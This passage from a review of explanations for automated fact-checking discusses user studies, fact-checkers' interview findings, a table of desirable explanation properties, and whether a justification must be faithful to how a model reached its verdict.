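Text explanations may work better than graphical ones. Warren and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Robbemond and colleagues in which people assessed the credibility of news and social media posts more accurately with text. None of these comparisons includes logic rules. ExFaKT's crowd test included them but didn't compare them with highlights or written summaries.

Combining explanations helps only if they agree. In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write two kinds of explanation. A "content" explanation describes a claim's wording, such as emotional language, and a "social" explanation describes who made or shared it. In their first experiment, on COVID-19 claims, people detected misinformation better with two explanations that agreed than with either kind alone. When the two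 conflicted, people did no better than with no explanation. A second experiment also found that agreement helped, for both COVID-19 and political claims.

Neither kind of explanation necessarily contains evidence about the claim. Models can use cues such as emotional wording and popularity as shortcuts, so an explanation that cites these cues could describe the model accurately and still lead readers to rely on them.

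A warning label may affect what people share more than the explanation that comes with it. Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues (2021), in *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?*, tested warnings attributed to a hypothetical system that combined AI with crowdsourced judgments. The warnings made people better at choosing what to share, with or without an explanation. Explanations seemed to improve these choices slightly more, but the evidence was weak, and explanations didn't increase people's stated trust in the warnings.

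### What professional fact-checkers ask for

Results from crowdworkers may not apply to professionals. In a 2024 study by Schmitt and colleagues, written explanations helped laypeople identify false information but didn't help journalists. Warren and colleagues, who cite that result, interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents about what would help them.

Nine of the ten interviewees mentioned the need to verify a system's output, and nine wanted a check that others could repeat. They wanted to know where the system had searched, which terms it had used and why it had chosen a source. One would have liked to be told, for example, that a tool had searched a person's tweets from the past 12 months and narrowed them down by keyword. The same interviewee had once followed a tool's link to an explanation and found a 20-page academic paper on deep learning.

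Several interviewees found certainty scores of little help. "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" one asked. Another wanted to know the reason for the doubt, for example that a report's author had often had papers retracted. Seven interviewees wanted to know where a system came from and what data developers had trained it on, partly because many tools work badly in languages other than English or with African accents.

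The fact-checkers also preferred primary sources, such as court documents and raw data, while many automated systems use Wikipedia or news articles. Even if a system perfectly explained a verdict based on a news article, they would still look for the original document.

Kotonya and Toni approached the same question from the developers' side. They compared the ten systems in their survey on eight desirable properties, seven from general work on machine learning explanations and one, impartiality, from journalism:

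| Property | What the explanation should do | Systems credited |
|---|---|---|
| Actionable | Correct the claim, show which part is wrong or point to credible sources | 0 |
| Causal | Use a full causal model of how inputs lead to predictions | 0 |
| Coherent | Fit what the reader knows, or at least natural laws | 3 |
| Context-full | Appear with enough context to be understood | 10 |
| Interactive | Let users give feedback | 2 |
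| Impartial | Keep biased evidence from influencing it | 2 |
| Parsimonious | Avoid redundant text | 7 |
| Chronological | Reflect when the claim was made and what people knew then | 0 |

The counts are generous, because a system got credit if its design addressed a property, however badly. They are also somewhat inconsistent. Kotonya and Toni say explanations from language generation don't count as coherent, but they credit their own summarizer with coherence.

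Some later systems do better on the missing properties. LOREN, for example, suggests a replacement for the phrase it labels as wrong, which is a step towards an actionable explanation. Chronology remains a problem because language models can use evidence published after a claim, whereas PolitiFact's rule is to judge a statement by the information available when someone made it.

Warren and colleagues object that these properties reflect what developers imagine makes a good explanation. But their interviews gave limited support to several of the properties, including impartiality and context. Fact-checkers also liked short explanations, unless they left out the details needed to repeat a check.

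The interviews support causality only in a different sense from Kotonya and Toni's. Kotonya and Toni require a causal model of the system's predictions, whereas the interviewees wanted an explanation that follows logical reasoning. An explanation could easily do that without describing what caused the prediction. None of the other seven properties requires faithfulness either.

### Does a useful justification have to be faithful?

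The fact-checkers disagreed about whether an explanation has to match a tool's inner workings. Some would accept one that didn't if they and their readers could understand it. One wanted a tool to show the clues that a video was manipulated, even if it had detected the manipulation in some other way. Another worried that a system describing its own methods might be "hallucinating the methodology".

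Journalists' articles are a good argument for the relaxed view. Several interviewees struggled to say how they reach a verdict, and some mentioned instinct or experience. Their research can be chaotic, but the published article leads to the conclusion step by step. The article doesn't record how the journalist came to believe the verdict, but readers don't need that record because they can follow the links and check the evidence.

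By that standard, the fourth Halvik justification is a good one. It says that the library has lent books every year since 1921, so it did not close in 2019. Readers can confirm this in the evidence and correctly conclude that the claim is false.

But this reader has learned about the library, not about the model, which still confuses opening dates with closing dates. A reader who found the justification convincing might later accept a wrong verdict caused by the same confusion. Sun warns that unfaithful explanations can create unjustified confidence and hide a model's failures.

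Both views seem right to me, for different uses. A justification that readers always check can be useful without being faithful. But checking takes time, and saving time was the explanation's main advantage in the experiment by Si and colleagues. People who had both the explanation and the paragraphs took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than people who had only the paragraphs. Someone who skips the check to save time is trusting the model, so it matters how the model reached its verdict.

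None of these user studies compared faithful explanations with unfaithful ones, so they can't show how much faithfulness helps. They do suggest that an explanation can persuade people without being faithful, since the mock-up SHAP graphics increased agreement even though no model had produced them.

Checking an explanation also can't reveal evidence that the system left out. Warren and colleagues note that a cherry-picked explanation could be highly persuasive, and that the cherry-picking may be harder to notice when documents are longer or more complex. To look for omissions, a fact-checker needs to know what the system searched for and what it rejected.

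Statements about the system itself need to be accurate, because readers can't check them against the evidence for the claim. A reader who is told that two conflicting sources lowered the model's certainty can confirm that the sources conflict, but not that the conflict lowered the model's certainty. Search terms and rejected sources are easier to report accurately, because ordinary software can log them as the system runs. Fact-checkers could get much of the information they asked for from these logs, without relying on a language model to generate a description of how the system worked.
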